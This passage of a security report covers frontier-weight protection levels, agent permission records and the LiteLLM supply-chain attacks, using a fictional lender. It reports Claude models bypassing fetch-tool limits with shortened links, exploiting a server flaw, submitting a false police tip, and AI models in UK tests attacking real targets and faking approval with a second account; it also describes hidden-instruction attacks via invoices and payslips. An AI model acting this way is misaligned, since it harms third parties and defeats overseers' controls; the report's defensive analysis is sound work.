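Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the main additions at SL3 and SL4. A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers.

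| Area | SL3 adds to SL2 | SL4 adds to SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| Access | Software interfaces that make copying difficult; approval by several people | Specialised hardware for outside connections; processors that protect the weights during use |
| Monitoring | Manual checks and automatic alerts for unusual activity | A delay that allows time for review; hardware protection for logs |
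| Staff | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| Suppliers | Suppliers as secure as the developer itself | Source-code audits for device hardware; approved software only |
| Testing | A well-funded outside red team with access to designs and code | Regular attempts to steal the developer's own weights |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four |

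SL3's dozens of items also include NIST SP 800-171, the list of requirements on which CMMC Level 2 is based. At SL4, developers build the most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software alone.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights because frontier models are so large. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to leave over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, it would take 185 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of the experts considered this control extremely useful and cheap, but others thought it would seriously hamper legitimate work and fail to stop thieves.

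### A European code without a number

The EU AI Act places separate duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. An early version of the code would have included one of RAND's levels. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based a sample safety framework on the code's third draft, from March 2025, and called for protection that met "at least RAND SL3 security goals".

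The final code, which the European Commission (2025) published that July, has no such number. Developers promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Each developer sets its own security goal and names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outsiders without state backing, so the minimum is still close to RAND's third class. However, two developers can name the same attackers and choose very different controls.

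The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a finding on any developer's weight security, so the public must for now rely on developers' own claims that they have met their goals.

### What Anthropic promises and who checks it

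Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its security goals and grades itself on them. In May 2025 it introduced protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which aim to keep weights from attackers without state backing. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices.

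The same report excludes three groups from the target: state-sponsored programmes aimed specifically at the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This exclusion is large because these employees are the best placed to copy a model. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 is a less demanding target than SL3 despite the matching number.

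Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, says that the company still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the scope of its protections, and believes no frontier developer can yet stop them. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten controls, and readers cannot tell which six. Publishing the caveats could help thieves, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

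Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models, meaning those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, attributes the change to the company's fear of falling behind less careful rivals.

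Anthropic's current roadmap has the more modest goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The company could therefore have a model for which it recommends SL4 before it finishes these improvements, which it does not describe as reaching SL4.

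Outside checks on Anthropic's weight security are limited. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but not its appendix on weight security. The policy requires an outside review of a full risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of any report, but the result may stay private. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its defences work. There is no clear sign that anyone independent has published an assessment of those defences.

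Comparisons between companies are even harder to find. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of a group working on SL5 estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and the speaker acknowledged that no company states its level publicly.

### Work towards SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security and keeps weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in use.

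The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, like those NIST is writing for AI. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. The task force has not yet established whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, or how a developer could train one model at several sites if data can travel between them only on physical media.

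Running a finished model may be easier to secure than training a new one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for buildings that only run models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. There is no clear sign that anyone has built an SL5 facility for running or training models.

Anthropic has tried parts of the idea on a small scale. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, according to its *Previous goals*. It had not concentrated on physical security to match, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. These are the company's own reports, and it has not yet published the loss in productivity.

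### A clear target that rests on judgement

Testers can imitate an attacker if the baseline names one. ETSI requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify the attacker, so an assessor cannot know how hard to try. A developer that claims SL3 can hire a red team with the skills of a major criminal group, give some of its members employee accounts and see whether they reach the weights. If they do, the system is not secure, but it may still have weaknesses even if they fail.

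This advantage shrinks against the most capable attackers, because no private red team can reproduce a state's best operation. Defenders also have few public cases to learn from. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The controls at each level rest mainly on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only on details of SL3. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company policy that mentions SL4 is best read as a statement of which attackers the company wants to stop, since nobody has shown that the listed controls would stop them.

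Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the classes may also need frequent revision because AI makes weaker attackers more capable. A blog commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 with the usual safeguards removed. In 10 of 122 runs, AI models attacked real targets on the internet without being told to. One tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change. A criminal group with such a model might manage attacks that the experts judged in 2024 only states could carry out.

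Security at the higher levels also slows research. Some of the experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the conflict, because researchers can run many experiments on a model without being able to copy it. They would not help much with the delays caused by complete isolation, which bans outside devices and so can slow even urgent repairs.

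Anthropic argues that a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful ones. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, but it is also plausible. It is a reason for governments to enforce a common minimum, and much the same reason applies in defence contracting.

### If open models are only months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no one needs to steal its weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are fully open. The blogger considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. That may overrate GLM 5.3, but the best open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

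If an open model catches up with a closed one after six months, a thief who needs four months to steal the closed model gains only a two-month lead. On this view, preventing the theft is not worth years of slower research.

Even a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, so that they could secure critical software before attackers had similar tools. A theft would have wiped out that head start. An intruder who stays in the network can also steal each new model as it appears, and so never falls months behind. Developers of open models might stop publishing their best work. Good weight security also makes it harder to tamper with a model, which is a danger whatever rivals release.

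The objection is right about older models but much weaker for the newest ones. It makes sense to match the protection to a model's lead over open models and relax it once an equally capable open model exists. The EU code similarly exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available for download. The comparison has to cover dangerous abilities separately, since an open model can match a closed one at writing essays and still be far worse at finding software flaws.

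### What a lender can borrow

The fictional lender does not need SL4, but it could copy the practice of writing down which attackers it intends to stop. The list might include criminals and employees acting alone, and exclude foreign intelligence services. The lender's controls would then be easier to test, and the managers who sign the risk register would have to accept the exclusions openly. The lender could also ask its language model provider which attackers the provider's defences are meant to stop, and which outsiders have tested them.

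RAND's rule that strong protection on one attack route does not make up for a gap in another applies to any company. If an analyst leaves a forgotten copy of last year's scoring model on a laptop, controls on the main server won't protect it. Most of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary IT security, such as multifactor authentication, prompt updates and staff training, so the lender may already have much of it.

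Other parts of the method depend on the size and value of frontier models. A scoring model might be only 10 megabytes. A thief could copy it out in 80 seconds even at one megabit per second, so limiting outgoing data would not protect it. Its weights are also worth less to a thief than the bank statements in the lender's document store.

Ranking attackers by skill would mislead the lender as well. That ranking works for frontier weights because a thief first has to break in or abuse an insider's access. The lender invites strangers to upload documents, and an applicant needs no hacking skill to hide instructions in white text on a white background. The lender would do better to group attackers by what they can already reach, starting with applicants and brokers, then employees and suppliers, and finally outsiders who have to break in.

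## Agents: recording what a system is allowed to do

An agent can do serious harm even if nobody steals or tampers with its model, because it has credentials for mailboxes, databases or bank accounts and can often use them without human approval. An inventory of models and datasets doesn't record what an agent can access or whether it needs approval to act.

### Two agents with the same bill of materials

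Suppose the fictional lender's developers build two versions of an agent to handle supplier invoices. Both use the same language model, libraries and order records, so an AIBOM would list the same components for each.

| | Drafting agent | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in the accounting system | Create draft payments | Create and send payments |
| Approval | A clerk sends every payment | None below £20,000 |
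| Memory | None between invoices | Remembers what suppliers have told it |

A criminal sends an £18,000 invoice in a real supplier's name, with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed its bank account. Both versions of the agent use the false account details. The version that can only draft payments puts them in a draft, where a clerk can notice that they differ from the supplier register. The version that can make payments sends the money to the criminal. Because it has stored the new details, it also sends the criminal the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice.

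The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA (2026) and four other national agencies, describes a similar failure. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses inherits the agent's privileges and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

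### What AgentRiskBOM records

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) proposes a bill of materials for what an agent may do. Some of its ten groups of fields are familiar, such as the owner and the model. Others are specific to agents, including the side effects of each tool, the scope of the agent's credentials, its level of autonomy, the actions that need approval and whether there is an emergency stop.

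The agent's record links to other bills of materials instead of copying them. The SBOM remains the authoritative source for libraries, and the AIBOM for where the model came from. If a supplier corrects its AIBOM, nobody has to correct the agent's record. However, any gaps in the linked documents also leave gaps in the agent's record, and most of the public models that Erfan and colleagues measured list no datasets. A company can enter a hash of a prompt to keep the text private, and can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

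A program then computes a risk score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside world, how long it keeps information in memory, and "governance weakness". Governance weakness rises if a dangerous tool has no approval step, if logs or an emergency stop are missing, if prompt changes are uncontrolled, or if credentials are too broad. Adding an approval step for a dangerous tool therefore lowers the agent's score, even though the agent keeps the tool. The lender's two agents handle the same data, but the one that makes payments would score higher on autonomy, tools, memory and governance weakness.

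Fixed rules also assign controls based on the entries. An agent with high autonomy and dangerous tools needs least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs. An agent that keeps sensitive data in lasting memory needs retention limits, among other controls. An agent that communicates with outsiders needs a list of permitted domains and approval before it sends anything.

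### An evaluation with easy tests

Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and all 13 fitted the format. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. Their main comparisons strongly favour the format.

| | AgentRiskBOM | AIBOM | SBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features covered, out of 16 | 14 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Risk categories visible | 100% | 20.9% | 10.5% |

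These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose the 16 features themselves and gave every older format zero on 13 of them. They counted a risk as visible if a record had the fields needed to notice it. Because they had designed their own fields around such risks, a result near 100% was almost guaranteed.

The researchers also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software found and correctly classified all of them. This would help a company that reviews each new version of an agent, but the test was easy because the software only compares two structured files. It cannot detect a change that nobody has entered in the records.

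The score itself is unreliable. Seven of the 13 agents combine high autonomy with dangerous tools, yet only AutoGPT, which scored 71 out of 100, is labelled "High". A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label to fewer than half of them. Dutta and Moharir accept that the labels need calibration and recommend using the score only to decide what to review first. The lender could use the fields without the score.

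The most worrying result is how poorly owners could reconstruct an incident from the available evidence. On a 100-point scale measuring this, coding agents did best, with an average of 34.6, while agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. The evaluation did not test whether security staff make better decisions when they have records that let them reconstruct an incident.

### A record for the invoice agent

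The lender chooses the drafting agent and lets it send suppliers three standard replies, such as a request for a missing order number. The record below follows the ten groups.

| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | invoice-agent 1.0; owner: head of finance; purpose: match invoices to orders and draft payments |
| Model | The provider's language model, fixed version; link to the provider's AIBOM |
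| Prompts | Hash of the system prompt; two people approve changes; text in invoices is untrusted |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, orders and supplier register; create draft payments; send standard replies to registered addresses |
| Memory and data | Prices and bank details; no memory between invoices |
| Running limits | 20 steps per invoice; no web browsing or code execution |
| Authority | Own account, with a key that expires daily; a clerk sends every payment; the heads of finance and IT can each stop the agent |
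| Other agents | None; the agent may not delegate |
| Audit | Documents read, tool calls and approvals, kept for 12 months where the agent cannot change them |
| Provenance | Date, signature, link to the SBOM |

The tools entry matters most because it shows that the agent reads text from strangers and can start a payment. The lender therefore has to assume that a stranger will try to start a payment through the agent.

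### Five minimum controls

Five controls follow from the record, and the lender can test each of them.

| Control | What it prevents here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent's actions appear under a clerk's name | Suspend the agent's account and check that no employee loses access |
| Least privilege | A hidden instruction changes the supplier register | Try to edit a bank account with the agent's key |
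| Approval for irreversible acts | Money leaves before anyone has looked | Try to send a payment with the agent's key |
| Logging | Nobody can explain a wrong payment | Pick a payment from last month and retrieve the invoice, the agent's steps and the clerk's name |
| Means of shutdown | The agent keeps drafting false payments during an investigation | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

The approval step has to be in the payment system, because a hidden instruction can override a line in the prompt that tells the agent to ask first. The clerk should also see the bank account from the supplier register next to the draft. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can approve a payment to a false account that the agent has accepted as real.

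To shut down the agent, the lender has to revoke its key, which stops new actions, and freeze any false drafts that may already be waiting for a clerk. Someone then has to process invoices by hand until the agent is running again.

The lender's existing controls include least privilege, logging and, for systems that can act, human confirmation. The lender would add a separate identity and a shutdown mechanism for every system that can act, including the collections agent.

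### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool.

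Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which withheld details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

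A record of permissions would have helped with some of these problems. An entry such as "can submit forms on any website" might have led a reviewer to object. The fetching tool's limits would have seemed adequate in a record, even though shortened links got around them. The record would not have included running commands on the server, because nobody had given Claude permission to do that. Network rules that the agent cannot change are a better defence against both the shortened links and the commands.

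Evaluators have sometimes left agents connected to the internet when the task did not need it, or without knowing the agents were connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used to enable internet access by default in its cyber tests, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets.

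Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins that occurred during tests of Claude built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A record copied from the test plan would have wrongly listed "no internet access".

One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) but missed the set that contained this case. Staff came across that set while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and the search found no further cases as severe.

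Outsiders can wait even longer to learn that they are affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

Anthropic had the transcript of the January break-in all along, so keeping logs was not enough. ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. For agents, at least, analysis should be a requirement too.

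In August, Anthropic made "no internet" the default for its cyber evaluations. It also deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations generally, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default.

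Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Outsiders will find that hard to verify, but anyone running a test can check whether a connection is closed. The lender can't disconnect an agent that has to read email, but it can restrict the agent to a few addresses and block forbidden actions before they run.

### Where the guidance of 2026 disagrees

The joint guidance and AgentRiskBOM's rules agree on least privilege, human approval for the most dangerous actions, and logging. They differ on which tasks agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On that advice, the lender should not run its collections agent, which can change borrowers' payment plans. AgentRiskBOM would instead attach more controls to such an agent. ISACA, an association of IT auditors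 and security professionals, includes a guide to classifying and handling data in its *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026). This suggests that ISACA expects some agents to work with sensitive data.

The six agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they include advice on high-stakes actions. Their restriction makes most sense as a starting point, since they also recommend widening an agent's access in stages as evaluations justify it. The lender could spend a few months letting its collections agent propose payment plans before deciding whether the agent may change any.

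Who may approve an action is also disputed. The joint guidance accepts approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and adds human approval only when they are high. Agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same hidden instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe.

AgentRiskBOM is stricter about messages and calls for approval before an agent sends anything outside. The joint guidance similarly lists "network egress" (data leaving the network) among the actions that may need a human check. For the invoice agent, either rule could do more harm than good. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of standard replies will soon stop reading them, and may then approve payments without reading them too. Fixed texts and registered addresses are enough protection for those replies.

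For a small company, the biggest problem with the joint guidance is its length. It recommends more than 100 practices, from separate accounts to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, and does not identify a minimum set. NIST has not yet published its overlays for agents. Until there is a short official list, the five controls above are a reasonable place to start.

### Can a record keep up with changing permissions?

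An employee can connect an agent to a new tool in minutes, so a record that the lender approves in December may be wrong by January. Good security practice makes records go out of date even faster. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is finished and extra rights that last for a single subtask, so an agent's permissions could change several times while it handles one invoice. An outdated record can be more dangerous than no record if a manager relies on it.

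People shouldn't have to write most of the record by hand. Every night, a program can export the agent's accounts, rights and tools from the systems that enforce them, compare the result with the last approved version, and send an alert if it finds a new right without an approval. For temporary rights, the record needs only the upper limit, such as "may read one supplier's contract for ten minutes".

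The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that is missing from it. An agent that someone forgets to register won't work, so its owner has a good reason to register it the same day.

This answers most of the objection, but a generated record still has gaps. The lender's mailbox, accounting system and bank each have their own list of permissions, and an agent that uses a clerk's login looks like the clerk in all three. None of these systems records the agent's purpose or whether clerks read what they approve, so a person has to add that information.

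Settings can also differ from what the agent can do, as the accidental internet connection showed. The lender should test the limits as well as export the settings. Once a week, a program could use the agent's key to try to edit a bank account, send a payment and open an outside website. If any of these attempts succeeds, the record is wrong, and the lender should stop the agent until someone has found out why.

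## Would a baseline have helped? The LiteLLM compromise and the breach data

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is a free software package that connects applications to language models from many providers, so computers that run it often hold keys to several AI services. The first attack, in March, is documented well enough to test each baseline control against it.

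### What happened in March

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used when building their software. A hacking group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the altered version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three contributing causes: the company had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the scanner could read.

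The attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The attackers did not change the main source code, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other computers and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

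The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a Google investigation that put the window for affected installations at more than six hours.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI runs the index and gives a time for each step. Its download count also looks too high for 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

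Downloads are a poor measure of harm, since one company's build servers may install the same package hundreds of times a day. The security vendor CloudSEK (2026) identified 434,000 software pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations that "may" have been affected. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caveat that these figures are reconstructed estimates of exposure and need independent verification.

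The clearest confirmed victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models. It was the first organisation to acknowledge a breach publicly, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including passports and video interviews. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Reports that some customers' datasets were exposed are unconfirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but it had no obvious way to know how many others there were.

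### Six controls against one attack

The table judges six common baseline controls, first for LiteLLM's maintainers and then for a company that installed the package.

| Control | At LiteLLM | At a company using LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Current component inventory | Faster response: shows which builds used Trivy | Faster response: shows which systems had the bad versions |
| Pinned and checked versions | Prevention: the altered scanner never runs | Prevention: the older version stays in place |
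| Short-lived credentials | Probable prevention: a stolen credential soon stops working | Limited harm: some stolen keys expire before anyone uses them |
| Separated environments | Prevention: the scanner cannot read publishing credentials | Limited harm: the malware finds fewer secrets |
| Outbound traffic limits | Possible prevention: the scanner may be unable to send the credentials out | Limited harm: the malware runs but may be unable to send anything |
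| Incident plan | Faster response | Faster response |

**Pinning** means telling the installer to use one exact version instead of the newest. It has the best evidence of the six. LiteLLM reports that customers who used its official Docker image (a package of the software and everything it needs) were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies. PyPI estimates from the download count that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned.

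Checking a hash would not have been enough by itself. The attackers uploaded the files through the project's real account, so a developer who chose the new version that morning and compared its hash with PyPI's would have found a match. PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recently published versions. A three-day cooldown, for example, would have skipped the March versions, which were available for less than three hours.

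A three-day cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware, although it fits easily within the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for applying fixes. PyPI advises companies to scan for known flaws so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. Companies that wait also benefit from the reports of users who don't. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users in March. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would notice a malicious release early, and PyPI would depend more on the researchers who scan new releases.

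**Short-lived credentials** help only if they expire before attackers use them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that after a second attack on LiteLLM in October, the attackers were trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A one-hour credential stolen at the start would have expired by then, but a one-day credential would still have worked. At LiteLLM itself, malware inside the build could have tried to use even a short-lived credential immediately.

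**Outbound limits** work best as a list of approved addresses. The March malware sent the data it stole to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, so an employee skimming the traffic logs could easily have missed it. A build server is easy to restrict because it needs few outside addresses. A live LiteLLM installation has to reach every AI provider its owner uses, so its list is longer and changes more often.

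**An inventory** would have shown a company where to look, but only if it covered indirect dependencies. Some companies had LiteLLM because another package, such as an agent framework, installed it. An AI bill of materials can list such components. But a build server may install a bad version at 11:00 and delete it by noon, so a company also needs a record of past builds.

**An incident plan** would have mattered most in the hours after the discovery. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the computer as stolen and replace it. A company that already knows who can replace each key, and which systems will stop working when it changes, can finish much sooner.

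The fictional lender would probably have avoided the compromise on four of its five systems, because it fixes and verifies the versions of the libraries they download. A build on 24 March would have used an older LiteLLM. The fifth system, the policy search tool, runs on a supplier's servers. If that supplier had installed the newest version, the lender could have lost whatever the tool held, and its own build process would not have prevented this.

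None of the six controls is specific to AI, which is unsurprising because the attackers stole ordinary passwords by an ordinary route and did not have to trick a model. The test is also generous, because it is easier to pick out the controls that would have stopped an attack once you know how it went. A security manager in February had to choose without that knowledge.

### What the maintainers fixed, and October

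LiteLLM's maintainers adopted several of these controls after March. According to their announcement, they moved security scans into isolated environments, put the release process in a separate code repository and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally made public in May. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file containing the key and identified that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. That tool held a credential with full owner rights to the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its code, although the agents only needed to propose changes.

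That week, the company had also relaxed its approval rule for releases so it could publish fixes faster. A release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve one. By then, the attackers had two engineers' credentials. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's credential would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway, so the excessive rights were the more serious failure.

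LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. A user who checked the signature could therefore have found it valid. In November the project stopped signing with a stored key, which leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release process could probably still obtain a valid signature. The short-lived publishing credentials did not help either, because the attackers controlled the process that used them.

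The bad version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October. Pinning with a three-day cooldown would have protected users in both attacks, whatever the maintainers did.

The events of October are better evidence about how controls are maintained than about which controls to choose. Timely revocation, limited rights and a second approver are all standard practice, and LiteLLM had at least begun to apply two of the three. An assessor visiting in early October would have found a much better release process than in March, but would have found the remaining weakness only by asking about a mistake made four months earlier.

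### Old practice or new provisions?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, emphasizes established practice. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) discuss AI companies whose frontier models broke into outside websites, including the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, during tests. They argue that these companies neglected basic precautions and monitored their tests poorly, and that the breaches would probably not have happened with "basic, common sense security protocols".

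Although their argument does not concern LiteLLM, both LiteLLM attacks support it, as do figures on how many companies neglect basic security. Researchers at the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet, and *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them accepted a default master key or required no login. The owners of those nearly 300 installations would gain more from setting a new password than from any provision on data poisoning. Security teams have limited time, and a new list of AI controls may distract them from basic controls they have not finished putting in place.

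Standards bodies accept much of this. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and many of ETSI's 72 provisions are ordinary security measures applied to AI systems. Both still write separate material for AI, because some attacks get past every ordinary control.

For example, if the lender has all six controls from the table fully in place, an applicant can still upload a payslip with a hidden instruction to inflate the income. The inventory lists the assistant correctly, all its software is pinned, its credentials are fresh, and it runs in its own environment with no unapproved connections. The false income still reaches the loan officer, because the applicant used the upload form as intended and the assistant sent nothing anywhere it should not. The incident plan doesn't start until someone notices the false income.

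The lender's remedy is to recalculate the income with an ordinary program. A team that thinks of a payslip as data, and not as possible instructions to the model, has no reason to add this check. Distrusting input from strangers is arguably old practice too, but with a provision on prompt injection the team would know where to apply it.

The EFF's case is strongest for systems that can work in isolation. If a model under test has no internet connection, it cannot attack a website, and the company does not need to understand why it would try. The lender's collections agent has to read borrowers' messages, so isolation cannot protect it. The AI provisions belong in the minimum controls for such systems, but a company whose AI gateway accepts a default password should fix that first.

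### What breach surveys can tell

The best-known survey figure on AI access controls comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97% of that group (about 76 of 78 organisations) lacked proper access controls for AI.

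The 97% figure lacks the comparison needed to show that access controls work. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind. The figure would be strong evidence for the controls if only half of companies whose AI had not been breached lacked them, but no evidence if 97% of those companies lacked them too. Victims may also report more gaps than other companies because investigators have just searched their systems for them.

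Wiz's researchers tested the installations themselves, so their scan does not rely on self-reporting. However, it measures only how many owners had applied a basic control, not how many of those without it were harmed.

General schemes have a longer record. The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure compares two groups and counts events that cost money. But companies choose whether to get certified, and careful ones are more likely to do so, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

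An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and each year 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If all the certified companies are careful and nine in ten of the uncertified ones are careless, 1% of certified companies and 9.1% of uncertified companies claim. Certified companies then make 89% fewer claims only because they are more careful. Cyber Essentials very probably has some effect, but the 92% figure could be far too high.

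In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University instead checked the scheme's controls against a sample of known vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The controls fully or partly mitigated most of them. This is good evidence that the controls can stop common attacks, as pinning would have done in March. It doesn't show how often companies keep the controls working, which was LiteLLM's problem in October, or whether blocked attackers find another way in.

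### A study that could settle it

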